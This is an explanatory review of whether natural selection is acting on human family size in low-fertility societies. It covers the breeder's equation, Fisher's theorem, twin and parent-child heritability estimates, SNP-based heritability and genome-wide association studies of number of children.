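# Natural selection on human fertility today, and whether populations are re-adapting to low birth rates

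## What must hold before a population counts as re-adapting

Natural selection makes inherited traits more common when the people who carry them leave more offspring than other people do. Where nearly every child lives to adulthood, as in rich countries today, most of the difference in how many copies of their genes people pass on comes from how many children they have. Family size has shrunk almost everywhere over the past sixty years, which looks odd to a biologist because any inherited tendency towards large families should spread.

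Demographers track the fall in fertility with the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if the current year's birth rates at each age applied throughout her life. The United Nations, in *World Fertility 2024* (2025), put the world rate at about 5 in the 1960s, 3.3 in 1990 and 2.2 in 2024. More than two thirds of the world's people live in countries below the replacement level, the rate at which a generation replaces itself (about 2.1 where mortality is low). In China, South Korea, Singapore and Ukraine the rate is under 1.0. The US rate is 1.6, a historic low (Chamie 2026, *Historic Low Fertility Rate in the United States*).

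The UN expects global fertility to reach 2.1 births per woman in 2050. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think it has probably dropped below replacement already, according to their abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). The two views differ partly because the economists set the global replacement level nearer 2.2, since more children die young in poor countries, as Aris (2026) reported in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*.

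Genetic change cannot explain a fall in birth rates this large in two generations, but we don't yet know whether selection has begun to counteract it. A population is re-adapting to low birth rates if inherited traits associated with having more children under modern conditions are becoming more common with each generation, by enough to raise family size.

### From family size to genetic change

In biology, fitness is an individual's genetic contribution to later generations relative to the contributions of others. Because fitness is relative, a low average birth rate is not, by itself, evidence for or against selection. If every woman had exactly one child, the population would halve each generation, but there would be no selection on family size.

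Researchers usually use the number of children ever born as a proxy for fitness. Gao (2024), in *Unveiling recent and ongoing adaptive selection in human populations*, considers it a good approximation in modern populations with low mortality, while Mills and Tropf (2024), in *Genetics and Reproductive Behaviour*, call it a largely imperfect one. Both descriptions are fair. The measure ignores whether the children go on to have children themselves, and it ignores the timing of births. If mothers in two family lines each have three children, the line with 20-year generations outgrows the line with 35-year generations.

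Calculating genetic change from differences in family size requires two more quantities, heritability and the selection differential. Heritability (h²) is the share of a trait's variation, in a given population and environment, that is associated with genetic differences. It describes a population rather than a person, and it can change when the environment does. The selection differential (S) is the trait's mean among parents, weighted by their number of children, minus its mean in their whole generation.

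Suppose half the mothers in a generation have their first child at 25 and half at 30, so the mean age at first birth is 27.5. The early starters average 2.4 children and the late starters 1.6. If each mother is counted once for every child she has, the mean becomes (25 × 2.4 + 30 × 1.6) / 4, which is 27.0. The selection differential is the change in the mean, minus 0.5 years.

The next generation will not start half a year earlier, because most of what separates early starters from late ones (schooling, money, when they happened to meet someone) does not travel through genes. The breeder's equation, which comes from work on livestock and crops, makes the correction:

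R = h²S

R, the response to selection, is the change in the trait's mean from one generation to the next that selection causes through inheritance. With a heritability of 0.15, R is 0.15 × (−0.5) = −0.075 years, so the average first birth would come about 27 days earlier each generation. Ten generations of the same selection, roughly three centuries, would make it nine months earlier.

The environment can change the age at which women give birth faster than selection does in the example. The average age of South Korean women giving birth rose by 0.2 years in 2025, to 33.8, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025* (2026). This figure covers all births, not only first ones, but the one-year rise is larger than the change in age at first birth that two generations of selection would produce in the example, and it is in the opposite direction.

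The equation can also predict a response where none will occur, which is an important problem in studies of humans. Suppose women in poor districts have their first child early and also have more children, purely because of the local economy. The selection differential is real, and age at first birth may be heritable for other reasons, but the genes that affect age at first birth have no connection with family size, so the response is zero. A trait must be *genetically* correlated with fitness to evolve, as McFarlane, Gorrell and colleagues (2014) point out in *Very low levels of direct additive genetic variance in fitness*, a study of red squirrels.

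### Why biologists expected little inherited variation

For much of the twentieth century, there was a theoretical reason to doubt that family size was heritable at all. In 1930 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. According to the theorem, the rate at which natural selection raises a population's mean fitness equals the additive genetic variance in fitness at that moment. Additive variance is the part that comes from genetic differences whose effects add together, which parents therefore pass on predictably.

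Selection uses up the inherited variation it depends on, because a variant that raises fitness spreads until everyone carries it and it no longer makes individuals differ. Long-continued selection should therefore leave little inherited variation in fitness, or in any trait closely related to it. Wild animals broadly fit this prediction. *The Origin of Additive Genetic Variance Driven by Positive Selection* cites heritabilities of zero in female red deer for total offspring, breeding success and lifespan, but much higher values for leg and jaw length. In *The quantitative genetics of fitness in a wild seabird*, Moiron, Charmantier and Bouwhuis (2022) used 28 years of records on about 6,000 common terns and estimated the additive variance in lifetime fitness at effectively zero. They reported high uncertainty, and their simulations showed that they might have missed a small amount of variance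 in one of the two components of lifetime fitness.

By the same argument, the number of children people have should have a heritability near zero. Rodgers, Hughes and colleagues (2001) acknowledged in *Genetic influence helps explain variation in human fertility* that even looking for genetic influence seemed inconsistent with how earlier researchers had read Fisher. But most twin studies have found some genetic influence, and Mills and Tropf's summary gives heritability estimates of 24 to 43 per cent for women.

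The theorem survives this, because it covers less than its early readers supposed. Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, showed that Fisher was describing only the part of the change in mean fitness that selection causes. Everything else he counted as change in the environment. Selection always improves a population's fit to "the conditions that existed an instant earlier", in Price's words, and conditions keep moving. Fisher had written out the whole balance himself, in an equation that Grafen (2020), in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, recovered from neglect:

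dM/dt = W − D − M/C

In this equation, M is mean fitness, measured as birth rate minus death rate, and dM/dt is its rate of change. W is the additive genetic variance in fitness, D is the rate at which a deteriorating environment lowers fitness, and M/C (with C a constant) represents the effects of crowding. Low birth rates are a case of a large D. Contraception, long schooling and costly housing count as deterioration in this equation only because they reduce births. Mean fitness can fall steeply even while W stays positive.

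### How a new environment creates inherited variation

A change in the environment can also make W larger. According to Gao, the environment can alter how genes affect a trait or how the trait affects fitness. Contraception plausibly did the second. Before it, couples who longed for children and couples who were indifferent might have had about the same number, since births followed from sex regardless of what people wanted. Genetic differences in the desire for children would then have had almost no effect on fitness, so selection would not have used them up. Once people can choose, these existing differences begin to affect family size without any new mutation.

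That story is hard to test directly, but it predicts that genetic influence on fertility should vary with social conditions. Kohler, Rodgers and Christensen (1999), in *Is Fertility Behavior in Our Genes?*, compared Danish twins born in 1870–1910 with twins born in 1953–64 and found that the size and pattern of genetic influences depended on sex and socioeconomic environment. Other species offer a rough guide to pace. *Realization of ongoing evolutionary adaptation in the field* lists wild populations that adapted to polluted soils, new predators, drought or herbicides within 5 to 20 generations, which implies that they already had usable genetic variation when conditions changed. That many human generations would take roughly 150 to 600 years, and the desire for fewer children is a less severe selection pressure than a herbicide.

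### The opportunity for selection

Before anyone measures inheritance, there is a quick way to see how much selection could possibly occur. The opportunity for selection is the variance in number of children divided by the square of the mean. (The geneticist James Crow's full index also has a term for deaths before reproductive age, which is close to zero where almost all children survive.)

The formula follows from taking the number of children itself as the trait. Counting each mother once per child gives a weighted mean that exceeds the ordinary mean by the variance divided by the mean. This excess is the selection differential. Dividing it by the mean gives the index, which expresses the differential as a proportion of the mean.

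Henneberg and Rühli (2026), in *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility*, give figures for several Polish groups, including 31 primary-school teachers in the town of Koło. In 1978 these teachers averaged 2.65 children, with a variance of 0.72, so the index is 0.72 / 2.65², or 0.10. The selection differential is 0.72 / 2.65, about 0.27 children. If genes accounted for all the variation among the teachers, the next generation would average 0.27 children more. With a heritability of 0.15, the gain is 0.04. The index is therefore an upper limit on the proportional gain in fertility, and it also limits selection on other traits. Within one generation, no trait can have a selection differential, in standard deviations of that trait, larger than the square root of the index. For the teachers, this limit is about 0.32.

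Henneberg and Rühli argue that birth control lowered this ceiling, because most women came to have one or two children whatever their biological capacity. Their own table doesn't fully fit that argument. A rural district in eastern Poland with 3.6 children per woman in 1963 has an index of 0.42, higher than the 0.30 of a village where women averaged 6.4. The index depends on how unequal family sizes are, and they can be very unequal even when the average is low if many people have no children. Henneberg and Rühli also hold that birth control has cut the heritability of fertility to near zero, which is hard to reconcile with the twin estimates. Their reasoning concerns fecundity, the physical ability to have children. Contraception may well have made family size depend less on fecundity and more on how many children people want.

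### Four tests

Calling a population re-adapting requires all of the following.

1. Family size varies. Any modern population passes, since some people have no children and others have four.
2. Parents pass on part of that variation genetically. It is not enough that large families run in families, because parents also hand down religion, money and ideas about what a normal household looks like.
3. The same genes stay favoured for several generations. Mills and Tropf are cautious on exactly this point: culture drives much of today's selection, culture changes fast, and only selection sustained in one direction over many generations produces significant genetic change. A variant that led to more children among women who married at 20 in 1955 may do nothing for women deciding at 33 whether to start.
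4. The response is large enough to matter against environmental change. The world's total fertility rate fell by nearly three children in about sixty years. Against a movement of that size, a gain of 0.04 children per generation would be undetectable.

### Selection, genetic change and rising birth rates

The claims that selection is happening, that genes are changing, and that birth rates are rising each need their own evidence, though people often treat them as one claim.

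Selection acts on a trait whenever people with more of it have more children than people with less. If the trait has no genetic connection with family size, this can continue for centuries without changing the gene pool. When genes do change, birth rates may still fall, because the environment lowers them more than the genetic change raises them.

Genetic change might also lower births. Henneberg and Rühli believe this has begun because relaxed selection on fecundity lets harmful mutations build up. In their model, inherited infertility leaves 35 per cent of couples childless early in the next century and all of them by about 2300. The model is hard to believe because of how it calculates the increase in childlessness. Each generation, it adds the square root of the ratio of the mutation rate to the strength of selection. In standard population genetics, that expression gives the frequency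 at which a harmful recessive variant settles, not the number of extra people it affects each generation. At their assumed mutation rate of one in 100,000, harmful mutations would actually accumulate several orders of magnitude more slowly.

Birth rates can rise without genetic change. South Korea's total fertility rate rose from 0.72 in 2023 to 0.80 in 2025, according to The Star's *South Korea's birthrate, the world's lowest, rises again* (2026), and two years is too short for a new generation to grow up and have children. KIHASA, a South Korean research institute, attributes the 2024 increase in births to a growing number of women aged 30 to 34 and a possible catch-up in marriages and births that couples postponed during the pandemic. Of the two, only the catch-up would affect the total fertility rate, which already accounts for the number of women at each age. The yearly rate falls when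 women postpone having children and recovers when they have them later, even if they end up with the same number of children. Completed fertility, the number of children women have had by the end of their childbearing years, avoids this problem, but demographers can't measure it until a generation reaches its late forties.

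## Estimating how much of family size is inherited, from twins and relatives

People from large families tend to have slightly larger families themselves. Researchers estimate how much of that resemblance is genetic by comparing relatives who share different amounts of DNA.

### Mothers, daughters and grandmothers

In 1930, Fisher tried to estimate how much of family size is inherited, in a chapter called *The Inheritance of Human Fertility*. He used a thousand mother-daughter pairs that the statistician Karl Pearson had taken from records of the British peerage. Daughters who were only children had 2.97 children on average, while daughters from families of twelve or more had 6.44. Overall, each extra child a mother had was associated with 0.21 more children for her daughter.

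Fisher doubled this slope to estimate heritability. A mother passes on half her genes, so even if genes determined family size completely, daughters would have on average only half an extra child for each extra child their mothers had. The observed slope is about 42 per cent of that maximum.

Family tradition could produce the same slope, so Fisher turned to grandmothers. Genetic resemblance halves with each generation, which means that the slope for grandmothers should be about 0.105. For paternal grandmothers he found 0.1065. The two generations together also gave him a second estimate of heritability. If heritability is h², mothers and daughters should correlate at h²/2 and grandmothers and granddaughters at h²/4, so

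(h²/2)² / (h²/4) = h²

With Fisher's correlations, 0.2096² / 0.1123 comes to 39 per cent, close to his first answer.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. With a thousand cases, the true correlation for grandmothers could plausibly be between 0.05 and 0.17, so the second formula could give anything from about 25 to 86 per cent. A family outlook that passed down at half strength each generation would also produce the halving, without any genetic influence. Fisher also argued against tradition on the grounds that members of the same family differ obviously in temperament, and that a girl who grows up in a crowded house may be put off large families as easily as she is won over. These are reasons to doubt that tradition explains everything, but we can't tell from them how much it does explain.

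Peers were also an unusual group. *The Impact of Intergenerationally-Transmitted Fertility and Nuptuality on Population Dynamics* (Murphy and Wang, 2003) reports that the correlation between parents' and children's family sizes is close to zero in most historical populations. For more recent populations, it gives an average of about 0.2, from a 1999 review by Murphy.

*The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2019) cites the same review for an average *heritability* of about 0.2. Murphy presumably knows what his own review measured, so 0.2 is best read as a parent-child correlation. A correlation of 0.2 implies a heritability of 0.4 if genes account for all of it, and 0.2 only if they account for half.

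Murphy (2013), in *Cross-national patterns of intergenerational continuities in childbearing in developed countries*, found that the correlation between parents' and children's family size persists across 46 populations in 28 countries but is no longer rising. Murphy (2012), in *Intergenerational fertility correlations in contemporary developing countries*, found that the correlation was positive but usually small among 93,000 women aged 45 to 49.

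The economist Bryan Caplan analysed a long-running US national survey in his blog post *American Fertility Still Runs in Families*. Between 1972 and 2022, respondents had on average 0.082 more children for each extra sibling. Doubling this slope gives 0.16. The slope for completed families is probably steeper, because many of the adults surveyed will have more children.

### What twins add

Twins of both kinds usually grow up in one household at the same time, but they share different amounts of DNA. Identical twins share all of it, while fraternal twins, like other siblings, share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. The twin method divides the variation in family size into three parts that add up to one:

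- h² is heritability.
- c² is the shared environment, meaning whatever makes children from the same home alike for reasons other than genes.
- e² is the unshared environment, which takes in everything else, including luck, most of the influence of spouses, and errors in the data.

Identical twins resemble each other because of all of h² and all of c². Fraternal twins have the same c² but only half of h²:

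r(identical) = h² + c²
r(fraternal) = ½h² + c²

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves half of h², so heritability is twice the difference between the two correlations.

*What Explains the Heritability of Completed Fertility?* (Briley, Tropf and Mills, 2016) reports correlations in number of children of 0.35 for 354 identical twin pairs and 0.21 for 579 fraternal pairs from a US national study.

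1. h² = 2 × (0.35 − 0.21) = 0.28
2. c² = 0.35 − 0.28 = 0.07
3. e² = 1 − 0.35 = 0.65

Doubling the difference between the correlations also doubles its error, so for samples of this size a rough 95 per cent interval for the heritability runs from about 0.04 to 0.52. The same researchers had more pairs from a British register of female volunteer twins, with correlations of 0.46 for identical twins and 0.24 for fraternal twins. From these pairs they estimated a heritability of 0.47 and no effect of shared environment.

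The unshared part is large in every sample, and luck is one reason. Fisher studied 10,276 married women who died in New South Wales around 1900, aged 46 or over. They averaged 6.19 children, with a variance of 16.18. If the women had differed only in luck, the variance would have been no larger than the mean, so luck could account for up to 38 per cent of the variance. The rest came from other differences between the women, and Fisher thought age at marriage was an important one.

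The simple formula can give impossible results. Kohler and Rodgers (2003), in *Education, Fertility, and Heritability*, studied Danish twins born between 1953 and 1962, who were at least 35 when the birth records ended. Among women, the correlation was 0.38 for 539 identical pairs and 0.16 for 844 fraternal pairs. The formula gives a heritability of 0.44 and a shared environment of −0.06, but a share cannot be negative. The researchers fitted a model that rules out negative shares and estimated heritability at 0.35 (with an interval of 0.23 to 0.42) and shared environment at 0.02.

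When identical twins are more than twice as alike as fraternal twins, some of the genetic effects may depend on particular combinations of variants. Identical twins share the whole combination, but parents break it up when they pass on half their genes. The breeder's equation uses only the additive part of genetic influence, so 0.44 would be too high even if it measured genetic influence perfectly. For Danish men, the correlations were 0.30 for identical twins and 0.17 for fraternal twins, and the model gave a heritability of 0.25, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.36.

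Other countries' estimates mostly fall in this range. Mills and Tropf cite a meta-analysis of twin studies up to 2015, in which heritability averages about 30 per cent across fertility traits. They also cite studies that found no genetic effect in the United States and in some Danish cohorts. Their earlier review, *The Biodemography of Fertility*, gives estimates of 0.24 to 0.28 for men's number of children. The intervals are so wide that a few null results are unsurprising even if the true figure is near 0.3 everywhere, but the Danish null results form a pattern.

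### How heritability changed as birth rates fell

Kohler and colleagues followed Danish twins through two periods of falling fertility. Genes accounted for about 30 to 50 per cent of the variation in number of children among women born in 1880–90 and after 1955, but much less in earlier cohorts and those in between. Collins and Page describe the estimated genetic share as rising from close to zero before the first decline to between 0.4 and 0.5 during it. For men, genetic effects on fertility were smaller and the effects of shared environment were larger.

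Murphy and Wang note that the estimate also fell quickly, from over 50 per cent to under 10 per cent between groups of women born about ten years apart, around 1890. A population's genes can't change that fast, so either the environment altered how much those genes mattered or the estimates are noisy.

Kohler and Rodgers favour an environmental explanation for the rise in heritability. In the older cohorts, the rise coincided with married couples starting to limit births deliberately, and it recurred almost exactly during the second fertility decline, which began in the late 1960s. They propose that looser social rules and wider opportunities give inherited preferences more influence over what people do.

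They tested the hypothesis within one generation, using 2,395 pairs of female twins born between 1953 and 1970. If wider opportunities let genes matter more, better-educated women should show more genetic influence. Each extra year of primary and secondary schooling raised the correlation between identical twins by about 0.05 and barely changed the correlation between fraternal twins, as the hypothesis predicts.

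The youngest women, though, were only 28 or 29 when the records ended and averaged 0.78 children, so twins with the same number of children may simply have started having them at the same time. Years of higher education also showed no consistent pattern. The result is not conclusive, but it makes pure noise a less plausible explanation.

Icelandic genealogies support the near-zero figure for earlier times. *Parents face quantity–quality trade-offs between reproduction and investment in offspring in Iceland* covers people born between 1700 and 1919. The correlation in number of children was −0.006 across 43,081 comparisons of parents with their children and 0.19 across 139,249 pairs of full siblings. Ordinary additive inheritance should make parents and children about as alike as siblings are, so the siblings' resemblance probably came from living through the same conditions.

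A zero correlation between the family sizes of parents and children does not quite prove zero heritability. Children from large families might have inherited a tendency to have more children, but receiving less land or care could have offset it. The two effects would have to cancel almost exactly, though, and Fisher's theorem also gives reason to expect low heritability before the decline.

Selection on the genes that now influence family size has been under way for only a few generations, because those genes made little difference before. Heritability may also change from one generation to the next, so it is risky to project re-adaptation far ahead from a single estimate.

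### Do the methods measure what they claim to?

The twin method assumes that identical twins do not experience more similar environments than fraternal twins in ways that affect family size. If they do, the resulting similarity is wrongly included in the genetic share. If similar treatment adds 0.05 to the identical twins' correlation, it adds twice that, 0.10, to the heritability estimate.

Researchers have tested the assumption on twins whose type had been misidentified. In studies that Kohler and Rodgers cite, fraternal twins who had been mistaken for identical were about as alike as other fraternal twins. Kohler and Rodgers see no evidence so far of a serious problem in applying the assumption to fertility, though they note that textbooks still recommend caution.

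Those tests mostly address how other people treat twins, but adult twins can also influence each other's family size. One sister's baby may prompt the other to start trying. If identical twins are closer, they may influence each other more, and the twin method would count the added similarity as genetic. Kohler and Rodgers suggest sibling influence as a possible reason why Danish female twins start having children slightly later than other women. They also point to studies of cousins, half-siblings and full siblings that reach conclusions similar to those from twins. Estimates from the measured DNA of unrelated people avoid the problem.

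By contrast, the twin method underestimates heritability when people marry partners like themselves. If people who are genetically inclined towards large families marry each other, their children receive similar variants from both parents, and fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant variation. If they share 60 per cent, the American correlations imply a heritability of (0.35 − 0.21) / 0.4, or 0.35 instead of 0.28, and the estimated effect of shared environment falls to zero. The same marriages inflate estimates based on parents and children, because a daughter resembles her mother partly through genes she received from her father.

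Spouses complicate these estimates even when they marry at random, because both partners influence how many children they have together. Suppose the wife's genes account for a fifth of the variation in couples' family sizes and the husband's genes for another fifth. Twin sisters marry unrelated men, so the twin method measures only the sisters' own fifth and assigns the husbands' fifth to the unshared environment. But a daughter inherits genes from both parents. If the same variants matter in both sexes, her family size correlates with her parents' at 0.2, and doubling that correlation gives 0.4, the couple's combined share.

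The combined share is the one that predicts the next generation's family size, so under these assumptions a twin estimate is only half of what the breeder's equation needs. The data don't support doubling it, because doubling a twin heritability of 0.3 would imply a parent-child correlation of 0.3 from genes alone, well above Murphy's average of 0.2. Either husbands' genes matter less than assumed, or the twin estimates are too high, or different genetic variants affect fertility in men and women. Verweij, Mills and colleagues consider the last explanation plausible.

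If only the woman's own genes affect how many children she has, a heritability of 0.3 predicts a parent-child correlation of 0.15. The observed correlation is 0.2, which leaves about 0.05 for upbringing. This fits the small share of variation attributed to shared environment in the American, British and Danish samples. Culture passed from parent to child seems to explain some of the resemblance in ordinary national samples, but less than genes do.

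But genetic and cultural influences are hard to separate. A woman whose inherited temperament draws her to a church that encourages large families will have more children, and twin studies count the difference as genetic. If the church changes its teaching, the same genes lose their effect on births.

Twins would also be a poor guide if they had unusual family sizes. This is a particular concern for fraternal twins, because fraternal twinning is associated with an inherited tendency to release more than one egg, and so with higher natural fertility. *Fertility rates across generations in twins and singletons*, a 2026 preprint, compared twins with non-twins among about 1.25 million people in Finnish registers born between 1945 and 1957. Female fraternal twins had modestly more children than female identical twins or non-twins, while men hardly differed. The difference among women did not carry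 over to the next generation. These results are reassuring for twin studies, although the preprint does not estimate heritability.

### Do more children mean more grandchildren?

The discussion so far has used the number of children as a proxy for fitness, but parents of many children may invest less in each one. Bolund and Lummaa (2017) explain in *The effects of resource availability and the demographic transition* that where this trade-off is severe, the number of grandchildren may be the better measure of genetic contribution.

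The best test among twins comes from a Swedish study, cited by Collins and Page, of 16,268 twins born between 1915 and 1929 and their children. Heritability was 24 per cent for number of children and 16 per cent for number of grandchildren. The genetic correlation between the two was perfect, meaning that the same genetic differences influenced both. The researchers found no sign of variants that increased the number of children but reduced the number of grandchildren. They warned against extending these results to other kinds of society.

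A correlation between people's numbers of children and grandchildren would be much weaker evidence of inheritance, because someone with eight children will usually have more grandchildren than someone with two, whether or not family size is inherited. *The impact of parental investment on lifetime reproductive success in Iceland* reports a correlation of 0.63 in the Icelandic genealogies, even though parents and children there do not resemble each other in family size at all.

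### The wish for children

A person with one child may have wanted only one, or may have wanted three but met a partner too late. If populations are to re-adapt to contraception, the obvious trait for selection to act on is the desire for children.

The alternative is selection on the physical ability to conceive. Beaujouan and Solaz argue in *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* that this plays only a minor role, because studies of populations without contraception have not found that the ability is inherited.

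According to Collins and Page, Rodgers and Doughty reported in 2000 that the heritability of Americans' desired, ideal and expected family sizes ranged from 0.24 to 0.76. The median for fertility was 0.33. Desired family size is the number of children someone would like, ideal family size may be an opinion about families in general, and expected family size is a forecast that allows for age, money and the lack of a partner. Parents' forecasts also include the children they already have, so the heritability of their expected family size partly repeats that of actual births.

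A high heritability for desired family size would matter little if the desire had no effect on births. According to Briley and colleagues, Miller and colleagues found in 2010 that preferences for family size share genetic influences with completed fertility, meaning that people genetically disposed to want large families tended to have them.

Researchers can also look for an inherited wish for children in what people do, rather than in what they say they want. Rodgers, Kohler and colleagues (2001), in *Behavior genetic modeling of human fertility*, asked Danish twins born between 1953 and 1959 how old they were when they, or their partners, first tried to conceive. Genetic influence was stronger on this age than on the number of children. That fits an inherited wish, since trying to conceive reflects intention more directly than a birth does. But people can want children early without wanting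 many, and they seldom try before they have found a partner.

The findings of Briley and colleagues appear to leave a smaller role for the desire for children. Personality, cognitive ability, education, and age at first marriage and first birth together accounted for all the genetic variation in completed fertility in both the American and the British sample. Most of that variation was associated with the timing of marriage and births. Higher agreeableness and lower conscientiousness were also associated with more children through genetic pathways, though the result for conscientiousness depended somewhat on the order in which the traits entered the model.

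This doesn't rule out an inherited wish for children, because someone who wants three has a reason to marry and start early. The way the researchers coded timing also creates part of its correlation with family size. They gave childless people an artificial age at first birth, either their current age or a cap of 50 in the American data and 45 in the British. A late "first birth" therefore often means no birth at all, so the timing variable is partly a measure of childlessness.

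People can also have fewer children than they want. Kohler and Rodgers list reasons that include chance in finding a partner, shocks to income and unexpectedly long waits to conceive. Each weakens selection on desired family size, even if that desire is strongly heritable.

To show that selection acts on how many children people want, researchers would need to ask twins as young adults, before they have any children, and then wait until their families are complete. Parents asked later may adjust their answers to the number of children they have. If one twin's desired number of children predicts the other twin's actual number better in identical than in fraternal pairs, some of the same genes influence both.

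Suppose, for illustration, that this correlation is 0.15 in identical pairs and 0.08 in fraternal pairs. Twice the difference is 0.14, which is the part of the correlation between desired family size and births that is due to genes. The strength of selection depends on how much family sizes vary relative to their mean. In the British twin sample, the standard deviation was 1.19 children and the mean 2.05, a ratio of 0.58. Multiplying 0.14 by 0.58 shows that desired family size would rise by 0.08 standard deviations per generation. If desired family size has a standard deviation of one child, the next generation would want 0.08 more children on average, all else being equal.

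A positive result in one cohort would establish selection only in that cohort. Researchers would then have to repeat the study on people born later, because in Denmark most of the genetic influence on family size disappeared within a decade.

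## Finding the genetic variants linked to family size

Twin studies estimate how much genes matter to family size, but they don't identify which genes are involved. Researchers can now cheaply read people's DNA at hundreds of thousands of single-nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs), places where it commonly differs by a single letter. They can use SNPs to estimate heritability from unrelated people, search for individual variants, and check whether the same variants matter in different countries and generations. Twin comparisons can't answer the last question, because both twins in a pair are the same age and usually live in the same country.

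### Heritability from unrelated people

Two strangers share slightly more or less DNA than the average pair. If genes influence family size, pairs who share more should have slightly more similar numbers of children. Strangers grew up in different homes, so a shared upbringing can't explain the similarity.

The usual method, known as GREML, starts by calculating the genetic similarity of every pair of people in the sample from about a million SNPs. It then fits a simple model:

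y = g + e

Here y is a person's number of children minus the average, g is the combined effect of all that person's SNPs, and e is everything else. The model assumes that two people's values of g are alike in proportion to their genetic similarity, and that their values of e are unrelated. SNP heritability is the variance of g divided by the variance of y.

If SNP heritability is 0.10, the family sizes of two people with a genetic similarity of 0.01 should correlate at only 0.001. The method works despite this weak signal because even a modest sample contains a very large number of pairs.

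Tropf, Stulp and colleagues (2015), in *Human Fertility, Molecular Genetics, and Natural Selection in Modern Societies*, were the first to apply this method to fertility, using British and Dutch women. Their 4,865 women aged 45 or over form almost 12 million pairs. Common variants explained 10 per cent of the variation in number of children (rough 95 per cent interval 0 to 20) and 15 per cent of the variation in age at first birth (7 to 23).

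The genetic correlation between the two traits was −0.62, so variants that go with a later first birth also tend to go with fewer children. The interval is wide, from about −0.1 to complete overlap. To see how much these shared variants matter, multiply the genetic correlation by the square root of the product of the two heritabilities. The joint model put the heritability of number of children at 0.08, which gives

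−0.62 × √(0.08 × 0.15) = −0.07

The overall correlation in the same model was −0.38. Common variants therefore account for about a fifth of the tendency for women who start having children late to have fewer. The rest comes from the women's circumstances and from genetic effects that the SNPs don't capture.

The same −0.07 gives a rough estimate of the response to selection. The standard deviation of family size in these samples was a little over half the mean, so age at first birth should fall by about 0.04 standard deviations, or two months, per generation. Instead, it has risen by four to five years since the 1970s in nearly all European countries and the United States. Tropf and colleagues describe this as the environment overriding evolution.

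### Why the estimates are lower than those from twins

Ten per cent is well below the 20 to 30 per cent that Tropf and colleagues cite from family studies. Shared environments may inflate the family estimates, and SNPs may miss some genetic influence. Genotyping detects a rare variant only if it tends to be inherited along with a common one. Rare variants could be especially important for fertility, since selection keeps variants that reduce it rare. SNP heritability also leaves out effects that depend on particular combinations of variants.

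More recent estimates have not settled the figure. *No genome-wide correlations and little shared genetic architecture between reproductive life-history traits* estimates the SNP heritability of number of children at 13 per cent among 4,602 Dutch women, with a margin of error that includes zero. Heritability is easier to estimate for age at first birth. It is 24 per cent in the same Dutch data and 29 per cent in UK Biobank, a database of about half a million British volunteers, according to *Complex genetics of female fertility*.

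The gap may also arise because genetic studies, unlike twin studies, often pool people from several countries and generations. If different variants matter in different settings, pooling will partly cancel out their effects.

### Different variants in different times and places

In *Mega-analysis of 31,396 individuals from 6 countries uncovers strong gene-environment interaction* (2016), Tropf, Verweij and colleagues tested this with data from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Sweden, Estonia and Australia. They divided each country's participants into those born before and after the point at which women began to postpone their first birth. That point ranged from 1939 in Australia to 1962 in Estonia.

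When the analysis treated everyone as one population, SNP heritability was only about 4 per cent for number of children and 5 per cent for age at first birth. The analysis then let genetic similarity have an extra effect in pairs of people who shared a country, a birth cohort or both.

| Source of genetic influence | Number of children (% of variation) | Age at first birth (% of variation) |
|---|---|---|
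| Shared by everyone | 0 | 1 |
| Extra within the same country | 7 | 0 |
| Extra within the same cohort | 6 | 0 |
| Extra within the same country and cohort | 9 | 18 |
| Total | 22 | 19 |

The totals are close to the estimates from families. The figures in the individual rows are much less certain, and the 7 per cent for sharing a country was not statistically significant.

The variants that influenced family size in a country seem to have kept at least some of their influence through a major change in family life, which is what re-adaptation requires. When the researchers compared the two cohorts directly within countries, the genetic correlation for number of children was 1.00, and even allowing for error it was probably above 0.3. SNP heritability within countries was also similar before and after postponement began, at 15 and 13 per cent. The researchers' statement in their abstract that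 they found no evidence of genetic effects on fertility being shared across time and space is therefore too strong for number of children.

Age at first birth may be different. Its genetic correlation between cohorts was 0.11, but the error was so large that the true figure could be almost anything. Twin estimates of its heritability also vary widely, from almost zero among Danish women born in 1931–52 to 35 per cent among British women born in the 1930s, according to *The Biodemography of Fertility*.

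The published version of the pooled analysis, *Hidden heritability due to heterogeneity across seven populations* (2017), covers 35,062 people and compares fertility with other traits. Pooling hid none of the SNP heritability of height, 20 per cent of that of body mass index, 37 per cent for education, 40 per cent for age at first birth and up to 75 per cent for number of children. The researchers concluded from simulations that the likely causes were differences in how studies measured the traits or in how genes act in each environment. Studies count children slightly differently (some include stillbirths, for example), but they are unlikely to measure family size so much less consistently than education. Differences in environment therefore probably explain most of the hidden heritability for number of children.

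### Searching one variant at a time

A genome-wide association study, or GWAS, tests millions of genetic variants one at a time. A person has zero, one or two copies of each variant, and researchers estimate how many more or fewer children people have, on average, for each copy. Because this amounts to roughly a million independent tests, the usual cut-off of one in twenty would produce about 50,000 false positives. Researchers therefore accept an association only if chance would produce it less than once in 20 million tests. They can then identify a locus, a stretch of DNA containing an associated variant, but the variant that has the effect may be one of its neighbours.

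The first large GWAS of fertility was Barban and colleagues' *Genome-wide analysis identifies 12 loci influencing human reproductive behavior* (2016). It analyzed number of children in 343,072 people and age at first birth in 251,151. Only three of the 12 loci were linked to number of children, according to *Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans*.

Mathieson, Day and colleagues (2023), in *Genome-wide analysis identifies genetic effects on reproductive success and ongoing natural selection*, more than doubled the sample to 785,604 people from 45 studies. They found 28 independent signals for number of children in men and women together, and six more when they analysed the sexes separately. A second scan, for childlessness among 450,082 people in UK Biobank, added nine, for a total of 43. A standard check suggested that ancestry differences within the samples produced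 little of the overall signal.

These results also show that some variants have the same effect in more than one setting, which rules out the extreme reading of the pooled analysis, that none do. Signals that become clear only when 45 studies are combined must reflect effects that many of those studies share. But a GWAS of this design is poor at finding variants that matter in only one country or generation, so its list is skewed towards variants with stable effects.

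The genetic correlation between men's and women's number of children was 0.74. Mothers and fathers must have the same total number of children, but the genetic influences on who ends up childless or has a large family apparently differ in part between the sexes. One variant in the oestrogen receptor gene *ESR1* had twice as large an effect in women as in men. This incomplete overlap slows evolution, because a variant that raises women's fertility may have little effect on the fertility of sons who inherit it.

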